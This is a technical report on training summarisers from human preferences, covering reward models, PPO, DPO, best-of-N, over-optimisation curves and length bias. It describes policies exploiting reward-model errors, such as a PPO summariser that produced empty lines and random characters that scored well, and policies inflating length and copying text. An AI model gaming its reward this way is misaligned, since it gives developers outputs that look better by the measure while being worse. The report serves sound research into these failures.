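# Reward-model overfitting and the trade-off between accuracy and brevity in preference-tuned summarisers

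## How a summariser is trained on human preferences

A summariser is a language model that writes a shorter version of a source document. For years, researchers usually trained summarisers by imitation, teaching the model to predict human-written summaries word by word. A weakness of imitation is that the training objective gives careless and careful summaries equal weight and does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing the wrong synonym.

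In preference tuning, people read two summaries of the same document and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and gives any summary a single score. The summariser is then trained to write summaries that score well. The reward model approximates human judgement from a limited number of comparisons. If it also fits the quirks of those comparisons, which is called reward-model overfitting, its scores for unfamiliar summaries can be wrong, and the summariser learns from them as readily as from correct scores. This is a particular problem for balancing accuracy and brevity, because a short summary has to leave things out, and some omissions make what remains false.

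Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same steps: get a model that can do the task, collect preferences, fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model against the reward model. Lambert lists preference tuning as one of three kinds of training that developers now apply after a model has learned to predict text. The other two are supervised training on examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. No program can check whether a summary is good, so summarisation still relies on preferences.

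This section uses the example of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Those models are tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use the task. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for example, uses it to compare a new training algorithm with the old one.

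### Collecting the comparisons

"TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read", and Reddit users put it before a summary of their own post. Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million such posts and kept 123,169, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They chose this narrow range to limit how much length could affect judgements of quality. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships, so results from this dataset may not generalise to other subjects. The team first trained a model to imitate the users' summaries, and this supervised model is the starting point for the later stages of training.

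For each post, the researchers then collected summaries from several sources, including the supervised model, the policy (the model in training) and the post's original author, and sent them in pairs to hired labellers. A labeller first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean, to catch ambiguities that someone who had read the post would miss. The labeller then compared both summaries against the post and rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

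### Turning comparisons into a score

A comparison says which summary won, and the policy needs a number. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, which assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the stronger item usually, though not always, wins:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

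Here $x$ is the post, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two summaries, $r(x,y)$ is the score of summary $y$ for post $x$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the model gives each summary a 50% chance of being preferred. A summary that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% predicted chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

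To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took the supervised model and added a small output layer that produces one number. They trained it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_c$ is the summary the labeller chose, $y_r$ the one the labeller rejected, $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. The loss is the surprise at each human choice. Scoring the chosen summary one point higher gives a loss of 0.31, scoring the two alike gives 0.69, and getting the order wrong by one point gives 1.31.

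The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale so that the summaries people wrote of their own posts averaged zero. More importantly, a score has meaning only relative to other summaries of the same post, because the loss doesn't tie any particular value to "accurate" or "good enough".

To limit overfitting, the team made only one pass over the data, and Lambert reports that this is still the most common practice for the same reason. They also trained between 3 and 10 copies of the reward model from different random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons, because they had found that the order of the data and the random starting values of the output layer both affected the result.

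### Optimising the summariser

In the last step the policy starts as a copy of the supervised model, writes summaries, and receives for each one the reward

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, writes summary $y$ for post $x$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original supervised model writes it. If the policy is much more likely than the supervised model to write a summary, the logarithm is large and the reward drops. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the size of this drop. The second term is called the KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

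The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and keeps its summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where the model's scores are somewhat reliable. If the policy moves too far, people judge its summaries to be worse. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, and their final 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended at a divergence of 14. The average deduction was therefore 0.7 points, less than a one-point lead of one summary over another.

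Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Labellers scored 45% of the larger policy's summaries 7 out of 7 for overall quality, compared with 23% of the reference summaries.

Several algorithms can do this optimising, and later sections refer to four of them.

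Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO also trains a second network to predict the expected reward. It raises the probability of tokens in summaries that earn more reward than predicted, and lowers it for tokens in summaries that earn less. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can change the policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops PPO's predicting network. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input. To calculate each output's advantage, it subtracts the group's mean reward from that output's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In mathematics the reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but a reward model can also supply it, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes.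 Preferences then enter training the same way as in PPO.

Best-of-N does not train the summariser further. It samples N summaries from the supervised model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This takes a lot of compute for each summary, but the output distribution stays surprisingly close to the supervised model's. The KL divergence between them is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 1.2 for the best of 8 and 5.2 for the best of 512. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, labellers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, although PPO had diverged further from the supervised model.

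Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known fact about the penalised objective above, which is that the policy maximising it has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solve this for $r$ and the score becomes $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the post. The Bradley-Terry formula uses score differences, so that term cancels, and the comparisons can train the policy directly:

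$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen summary relative to the rejected one, and the update is largest where the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. On the TL;DR task in 2023, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. DPO does not remove the problem this report covers, because it uses the same labels and a reward function is still implicit in the policy. Developers can train with both methods on one set of pairs, as *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) did. In that study, the PPO policy soon began producing empty lines and random characters, which scored well.

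### What makes one summary better than another

So far "better" has meant whatever the labeller picked. It is really a bundle of qualities, and four of them matter here.

A summary is faithful if the source document supports every claim in it, and factual if every claim is true, whether or not the source contains it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, illustrate the difference with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith becoming the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary placed the election in 2016. The year is correct but does not appear in the article, so the detail is factual but unfaithful. Another system described Sadiq Khan, Goldsmith's likely Labour rival, as a former mayor of London. The article mentions Khan but does not describe him that way.

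Maynez and colleagues call the Khan error intrinsic, because it distorts material from the source, and the date extrinsic, because it comes from outside the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes a little more sharply between contradicting a source and adding to it. Suppose an article reports that the US regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine contradicts it, as a reader can prove by checking the article. A summary adding that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine might be right or wrong, and a reader can't tell which from the article.

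Researchers disagree about whether a summary should be faulted for adding true information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues accept background knowledge if it is correct and improves the summary. The scoring guide that Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers is stricter, limiting a summary to 5 out of 7 for accuracy if it contains any statement, however small, that is not in the post. (Their "accuracy" is close to what this report calls faithfulness.) The strict rule has odd effects. On a set of news articles, labellers often preferred the article's first three sentences to the highlights the news sites had published. The researchers examined the 20 most lopsided of 143 such judgements and found that in 10 of them the highlights contained information missing from the article. Some of that information was presumably true, but it looked made up to labellers who had only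 the article to go by.

Coverage is the share of the source's important information that the summary conveys. In the labellers' guide, a summary that lacks even one piece of information needed to understand the situation gets a 4. Conciseness means using few words on anything other than important information, so even a ten-word summary is not concise if five of its words are wasted. The guide has no scale for conciseness and covers it only in a line of the general instructions, about whether the summary is "short and to-the-point".

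Those general instructions told labellers to give most weight to essence (whether the summary represents the post well), followed by clarity, accuracy, purpose (whether the summary serves the same purpose as the post), conciseness and style. Accuracy therefore ranks above conciseness, but the instructions set no hard rules for trading one quality against another, and labellers were expected to learn this through practice.

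A post can run to 512 tokens but its summary only to 48, so the writer has to trade coverage against accuracy. Cutting filler makes room for more points without losing any content. Once the filler is gone, each added point takes tokens from the points already there. The writer can drop a point, which lowers coverage, or squeeze several into one looser statement, which risks saying something the post does not. Qualifications are easy to cut because a sentence still reads well without its "I'm worried that".

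### Seven votes on a wedding dress

One of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues print illustrates the choice. A woman writes that she is going to look at wedding dresses on Friday and feels very anxious about it. Her mother left when she was 14, and she doesn't know whether trying on dresses will make her break down. Her future mother-in-law is coming along and might take offence. She has also had fights about the church and the venue, her best friend lives out of state, and her sister, with whom she isn't close, expects to be maid of honour. She makes at least seven separate points, so a 48-token summary that gave them equal space would have about seven tokens for each.

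In Summary A, she is unsure whether to try on wedding dresses and doubts that her bridal party can get things done. In Summary B, she thinks she will "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law.

The researchers judged A inaccurate because the woman never says she doubts whether to try on dresses; she is anxious about how she will react. They judged B entirely accurate but thought it missed the post's general point. B's accuracy is debatable, since the post expresses a worry about crying and B presents it as an expectation. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. The example is not typical, because the researchers picked it from ten close votes for its conflict between accuracy and coverage. Choosing A was consistent with the labellers' instructions, which put essence above accuracy.

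Disagreement was common on ordinary pairs too. On comparisons between summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%. Given margins of error of two and four points respectively, the labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Over the whole training set, labellers matched researchers 73% of the time and one another 72%. Taking the majority vote of three labellers removed some of the noise and raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still collected only one label for most pairs, so that the same effort would cover more pairs.

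If all seven votes on the wedding-dress pair were used as separate training examples, the reward model's loss on that pair would be lowest when A scored $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29 points, higher than B. That lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 57% for A, which matches the four-to-three vote. Usually, though, a pair has only one label, which would show that A won, or that B won if one of the three labellers who preferred B happened to get the task. The loss on a single label has no minimum because it keeps shrinking as the winner's lead grows. Other comparisons and the decision to stop training after one pass limit that lead. A reward model with enough capacity and too few comparisons can become confident about a question on which people split almost evenly.

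The label also doesn't record why the labeller preferred A. A covers more of the post, but it also has 26 words to B's 14, two sentences instead of one, a calmer tone, and a false claim. Training raises the score of whatever distinguishes A from B, and only other comparisons can show which of these differences led to the preference. Some features accompany preferred summaries so regularly that the other comparisons can't separate them from the causes, and length is the best-known example.

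Optimisation then magnifies the result. In the fair version, A is ahead by 0.29 points. If the supervised model was equally likely to write either summary, the formula for the best possible policy gives odds of A over B of $e^{0.29/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ the odds are four to three, the same as the vote. At $\beta=0.05$, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, they are $(4/3)^{20}$, or about 315 to one. A real training run stops well short of this optimum, but it pushes the policy towards writing A, the inaccurate summary, nearly every time.

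## Why a higher reward score can mean a worse summary

Researchers use the word "overfitting" for two different failures in preference tuning. In reward-model overfitting, the reward model learns quirks of the comparisons it was trained on and misjudges new summaries. In over-optimisation, the policy trains against a fixed reward model for so long that the score keeps rising while the summaries get worse. Stiennon and colleagues mean over-optimisation when they write that optimising against their reward model "eventually overfits".

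Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training data. They can do this before training any summariser, but the test detects only reward-model overfitting. A reward model can do well on it and still be a bad target for training. Over-optimisation shows up only in the trained summariser's own summaries, so someone has to read those.

### Too few comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 TL;DR comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the parameters raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, a developer would need roughly three times as many comparisons to match the gain from doubling the model's size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was nearly as accurate as a single labeller.

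An average like this can hide systematic errors. The team took summaries of posts from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 25% of the time. Most of the training data consists of relationship posts, and many of the people who write them do want advice, so the smaller model had presumably learned to reward the phrase wherever it appeared.

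Developers usually make a single pass over the comparisons to limit this kind of overfitting, but in one direct test extra passes made almost no difference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons for either one pass or four. Held-out loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, where guessing gives 0.693. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as four passes over 2,000, lowered the loss to 0.655. The extra passes also failed to improve the outputs chosen with the reward models. The researchers picked these data sizes because reward models in their setting learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so the result may not carry over to larger datasets. It does suggest that a developer with a weak reward model should collect more labels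 before reusing the old ones.

### Equally accurate reward models can disagree

Reward models with similar held-out accuracy can also behave differently once a policy trains against them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text each one read. For each task, the researchers then trained every copy five times on preference data, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per size.

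The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out TL;DR pairs. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The researchers next used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries and scored its pick with the other models. An ordinary summary scored 0.67 on average. The pick scored 2.88 with the model that chose it, 2.63 with models built on the same pretrained copy, and 2.35 with models built on other copies. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared when an equally accurate model built on a different copy did the scoring. With the smallest models, of 220 million parameters, a fifth disappeared, so larger models did not close the gap. Two of the largest models from different pretrained copies picked the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time.

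This is called underspecification. Several different scoring rules fit the comparisons about equally well, and chance decides which one a reward model learns. The rules mostly rank ordinary summaries the same way, but picking the highest-scoring of 64 summaries favours unusual ones to which one particular rule gives an extreme score. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. As training went on, the 25 reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's summaries, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

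### When averaging reward models helps

If different reward models make different mistakes, it makes sense to average several of them, a method called ensembling. How much this helps depends on how far their mistakes coincide. Suppose each model's error has variance $\tau^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of an average of $k$ models then has variance

$$\tau^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

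Averaging five models with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to a fifth of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only 16%, and adding more models can never bring it below 80% of the original, because averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the models share.

The experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues fit this. On TL;DR, a single 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model preferred its choices to the supervised model's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models that shared a pretrained copy raised this to 87.3%, and averaging those of five separately pretrained ones raised it to 90.0%. The expense of separate pretraining is an obstacle for anyone outside a large laboratory.

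The ensembles reduced over-optimisation under reinforcement learning but did not stop it. When the researchers lowered the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 with the smallest reward models, the judge's average score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 for the policy trained against a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 for the one trained against five separately pretrained models. These figures may understate over-optimisation, because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. The researchers found more over-optimisation when they instead used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons, as the judge.

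Every member of the ensemble shared the remaining errors. In the TL;DR comparisons, the preferred summaries copied slightly more text from the post than the rejected ones did. After training against the ensemble, the policy copied twice as much as before. Its summaries also doubled in length, which is the most familiar of these errors. In a separate dialogue task, half of the trained policy's answers were lists, compared with 8% of those in the preference data. Some versions of the ensemble lowered the score when members disagreed, but the members agreed on these errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on the same data disagree usefully about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

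Reward models from different developers might be more varied. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on legal and general questions, each with a good answer and one containing a planted flaw. When the flaw was fake or unsupported authority, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher 34% of the time, while a 1.8-billion-parameter model from another developer did so 94% of the time. Averaging could help there. But in one category of broken legal reasoning, none of the eight got above 79%, and five were below 62%. Larger models did not always do better, as the 20-billion-parameter model had a lower overall score than two models less than half its size. *HARVE* did not test ensembles or summarisation tasks.

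### The rise and fall on TL;DR

To measure over-optimisation directly, Stiennon and colleagues froze an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and trained a range of policies against it with different KL coefficients. A coefficient of 0.10 gave a policy 3.8 nats from the supervised model, and 0.05 gave one 19 nats away. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) The furthest policy was 250 nats away. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones.

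With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With further optimisation, their preference fell short of the prediction and then dropped. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' judgements, so a developer choosing between two policies would do better to take the one with the lower score. The reward model stayed the same throughout, while optimisation changed the summaries it had to score.

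The researchers ran a similar test on ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of their reward models. ROUGE is a fixed formula that isn't trained on comparisons, so it can't overfit them. Optimising it too hard still made the summaries worse, which shows that an imperfect measure can be over-optimised even if it was never trained.

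ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' choices about 57% of the time on pairs from the supervised models, and about 50%, no better than chance, on pairs from the preference-tuned model. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model's agreement with labellers fell too, from 70% to 62%. Agreement between labellers fell from 71% to 60%, so the reward model still agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with each other.

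### The shape of the curve

Human labels are too expensive for drawing many such curves, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgement. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, or proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed. The prompts were written instructions of many kinds, so the results are not specific to summaries.

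Their curves use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score, set to zero at the start, follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-N, $a$ is the rate at which quality first improves. In both formulas, $b$ controls how quickly the improvement runs out.

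The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero and its height is $a^2/4b$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = a/b$, which is twice the distance of the peak and so four times the KL divergence.

Turning this into a number of samples requires the formula for the divergence of best-of-N from the previous section, which a short calculation explains. Take every summary the supervised model might write for a post, and let $u$ be the share of them that score lower than a given one. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ samples it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, because all the others have to score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

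$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

If some summaries tie, the true divergence is a little lower.

With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples.

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 5.2 | 2.29 | 0.98 |
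| 2,048 | 6.6 | 2.57 | 0.92 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's score would keep rising down the whole table. The gold score falls slowly because divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, and it would take about 24 million samples to bring the gold score back to zero. The last row corresponds to a real test. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran 60,000, and the formula predicted the outcome well.

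The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is $a - b - b\log d$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and its height is $b$ times that distance. The gold score returns to zero at $e$ times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence. With $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0.3$, which are again invented values, the peak is at 20 nats and the score returns to zero at 148 nats. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope approaches infinity.

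Best-of-N and reinforcement learning move away from the starting model at very different rates as they optimise. Best-of-N selects from the starting model's own outputs, while reinforcement learning changes the model step by step, and some of those changes affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. A divergence of 10 nats may therefore be far past the peak for one method and well short of it for the other. The methods look much more alike when optimisation is measured by proxy score instead of divergence.

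One of the prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A very small proxy, with 12 million parameters, scored "A sponge" highest among 10 sampled answers. With 100 to 1,000 samples, its top answer was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000 samples, its top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored that answer above "A sponge", so the gold model evidently judges riddles poorly. The experiment measures how far the proxy drifts from the gold model, and any gap between the gold model and people's judgments is additional.

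### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the reward model does not always make true quality fall as the reward score rises. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero and equal variance. A summary that scores 2 then has an expected true quality of 1, because on average half of the score is noise. Optimising the score therefore improves quality by less than the score rises, but a higher score still means a better summary on average.

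A decline requires something more, such as very large errors being much more common than a bell curve allows, or errors growing as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues think that growing errors explain most of the decline they measured, and that the constant $b$ mostly captures them. Their example is a reward model trained only on cases where a longer answer is better, which keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their scores held up better under optimisation. A larger policy gained less from the training because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

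Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new summaries and retrain the reward model. If a policy covers distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

so retraining adds $b\,d\log k$. The result assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Stiennon and colleagues had already done something similar in practice. The training data for their final reward model included about 8,300 pairs written by two policies that they had optimised against the previous one.

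### What the KL penalty can't do

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it does not correct the reward model's errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with the penalty reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence than one trained without it, but its gold score was no higher. The penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping the training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

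A policy can also change greatly while its divergence from the supervised model stays small. Suppose the supervised model writes a certain kind of bad summary once in a million attempts. A policy that always writes that kind has a divergence of $\log(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 13.8 nats. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy on TL;DR had a divergence of 14 nats, which is consistent with either a much better summariser or one that produces only a rare mistake. With the penalty coefficient used there, 0.05, the penalty for always making the mistake would be 0.69 points. If the reward model overrates such summaries by more than that, the training objective favours them.

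How bad this can get depends on how common very large errors in the reward model are. Suppose the errors are unrelated to quality. If they follow a bell curve, an error of $t$ standard deviations has a probability of roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, so making such errors routine requires a KL divergence of about $t^2/2$ nats from the starting policy. The penalty on that divergence grows faster than the reward and eventually outweighs it. If the errors instead have a heavy tail, where extreme values are much more common, and errors larger than $t$ have probability $1/t^2$, the divergence is only $2\log t$ nats. The penalised reward, $t - 2\beta\log t$, then grows without limit for any penalty coefficient $\beta$. The policy can keep increasing it by producing larger errors, and because those errors are unrelated to quality, its summaries end up no better than the ones it started with. To know which case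 applies, a developer would have to measure the reward model's errors on outputs so rare that ordinary test data hardly contain any.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods on TL;DR and measured quality by GPT-4's choices between summaries. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. A curve quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N, fitted about equally well, so the data confirm that quality rises and then falls but don't settle the exact shape of the curve.

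The DPO loss helps explain how this can happen. Because it is a relative measure, training can reduce it by making both the chosen and the rejected summary less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability has to go to other summaries, possibly ones that labellers never compared. Correcting the loss for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

### How far the comparisons can take a policy

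Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their idealised model, true quality varies between responses along a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and no policy can gain more than

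$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term is there because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. The most a policy can do with them is pick the best relevant one, and the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average. Once $K$ passes that second term, more divergence can't buy more quality. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

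Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for the true reward, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak true score rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for this formula. The prompts came from general chat. The experiments used no human labels, and they selected and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy.

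For the 64,832 TL;DR comparisons, the limit would be at most 11.8 nats, and the two final policies ended at 14 and 18 nats. This does not prove that Stiennon and colleagues optimised too far. Some of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect quality. Also, in the idealised model, comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third, whereas a real reward model generalises from one summary to another.

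## Why reward models prefer longer summaries

Length is one of the easiest patterns for a reward model to learn from labellers' comparisons and apply to new summaries. The model can measure length without understanding the post, and in most preference data the longer output wins somewhat more often than it loses. Part of this preference is justified, because a longer summary can convey more. Length bias is the preference for longer output beyond what its content justifies.

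### Longer summaries often are better

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing TL;DR summaries with small edits. The averages they report imply that about three quarters of these edits made the summary longer. This is unsurprising, because summaries of at most 48 tokens nearly always leave something out. Labellers also rated summaries on seven-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The preference-tuned policies beat the supervised models on all four, and coverage improved most. Across the models, summaries with better coverage also tended to get better overall scores.

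News articles show the same pattern. Labellers rated an article's first three sentences 6.23 on average for overall quality and the news site's own highlights 5.54. The three sentences averaged 475 characters and the highlights 314. A regression on length predicts that the three sentences would have scored 5.68 at the highlights' length, so about four fifths of the gap is associated with length. In 13 of the 20 most lopsided judgements, the highlights omitted one of the article's key points.

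Extra length improves some summaries more than others. The larger policy trained on Reddit posts averaged only 175 characters when summarising news articles, and each additional 100 characters was associated with a 0.87-point increase in quality. For the four kinds of summary that averaged 300 characters or more, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.37 points. A reward model that learns the value of extra length from very short summaries can therefore overvalue it in longer ones.

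The preference-tuned policies wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users had. To measure how much this helped them, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted each labeller's choice from the policies that wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero, which corresponds to equal lengths, lowered the policies' estimated win rate against the human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy. Differences in length accounted for about a third of that policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

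The length correction removes both the credit that longer summaries earn through better content and the credit they get for length alone. A summary that makes one more point is usually longer, so the regression attributes the value of that point to length. The 65% figure estimates the win rate for summaries of equal length, not the win rate that labellers without length bias would produce.

### The reward model goes further than the labellers

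Stiennon and colleagues also counted how often labellers and reward models sided with the longer of two summaries written by the same model.

| Summaries compared | Labellers | 1.3-billion reward model | 6.7-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 1.3-billion supervised model | 54.4% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| TL;DR, 6.7-billion supervised model | 56.9% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| TL;DR, 6.7-billion preference-tuned policy | 55.8% | 62.0% | 59.8% |
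| News, 6.7-billion supervised model | 62.4% | 60.6% | 64.7% |

In the second row, which has the smallest margins of error, the larger reward model chose the longer summary 3.4 percentage points more often than labellers did. The reward model was about as error-prone as the labellers: it agreed with them 69.7% of the time, and they agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from labellers making more random errors, which would pull their figure towards 50%. The reward model's errors leaned towards the longer summary, though the excess is small and does not appear in the first row.

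The labellers' edits give a clearer test, because each edit was meant to improve the summary. When an edit made the summary shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while a second group of labellers preferred it 76.4% of the time. (A table in the paper's appendix gives these figures as 66.0% and 76.2%.) When an edit made the summary longer, the reward model and the labellers favoured the edited version at almost the same rate, 89.2% and 88.6%.

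A larger reward model did not reduce the preference for longer summaries. According to the appendix, both reward models recognised improvements 23 percentage points more often when an edit lengthened the summary than when it shortened it, compared with 12 points for labellers. The larger model did slightly better on both kinds of edit.

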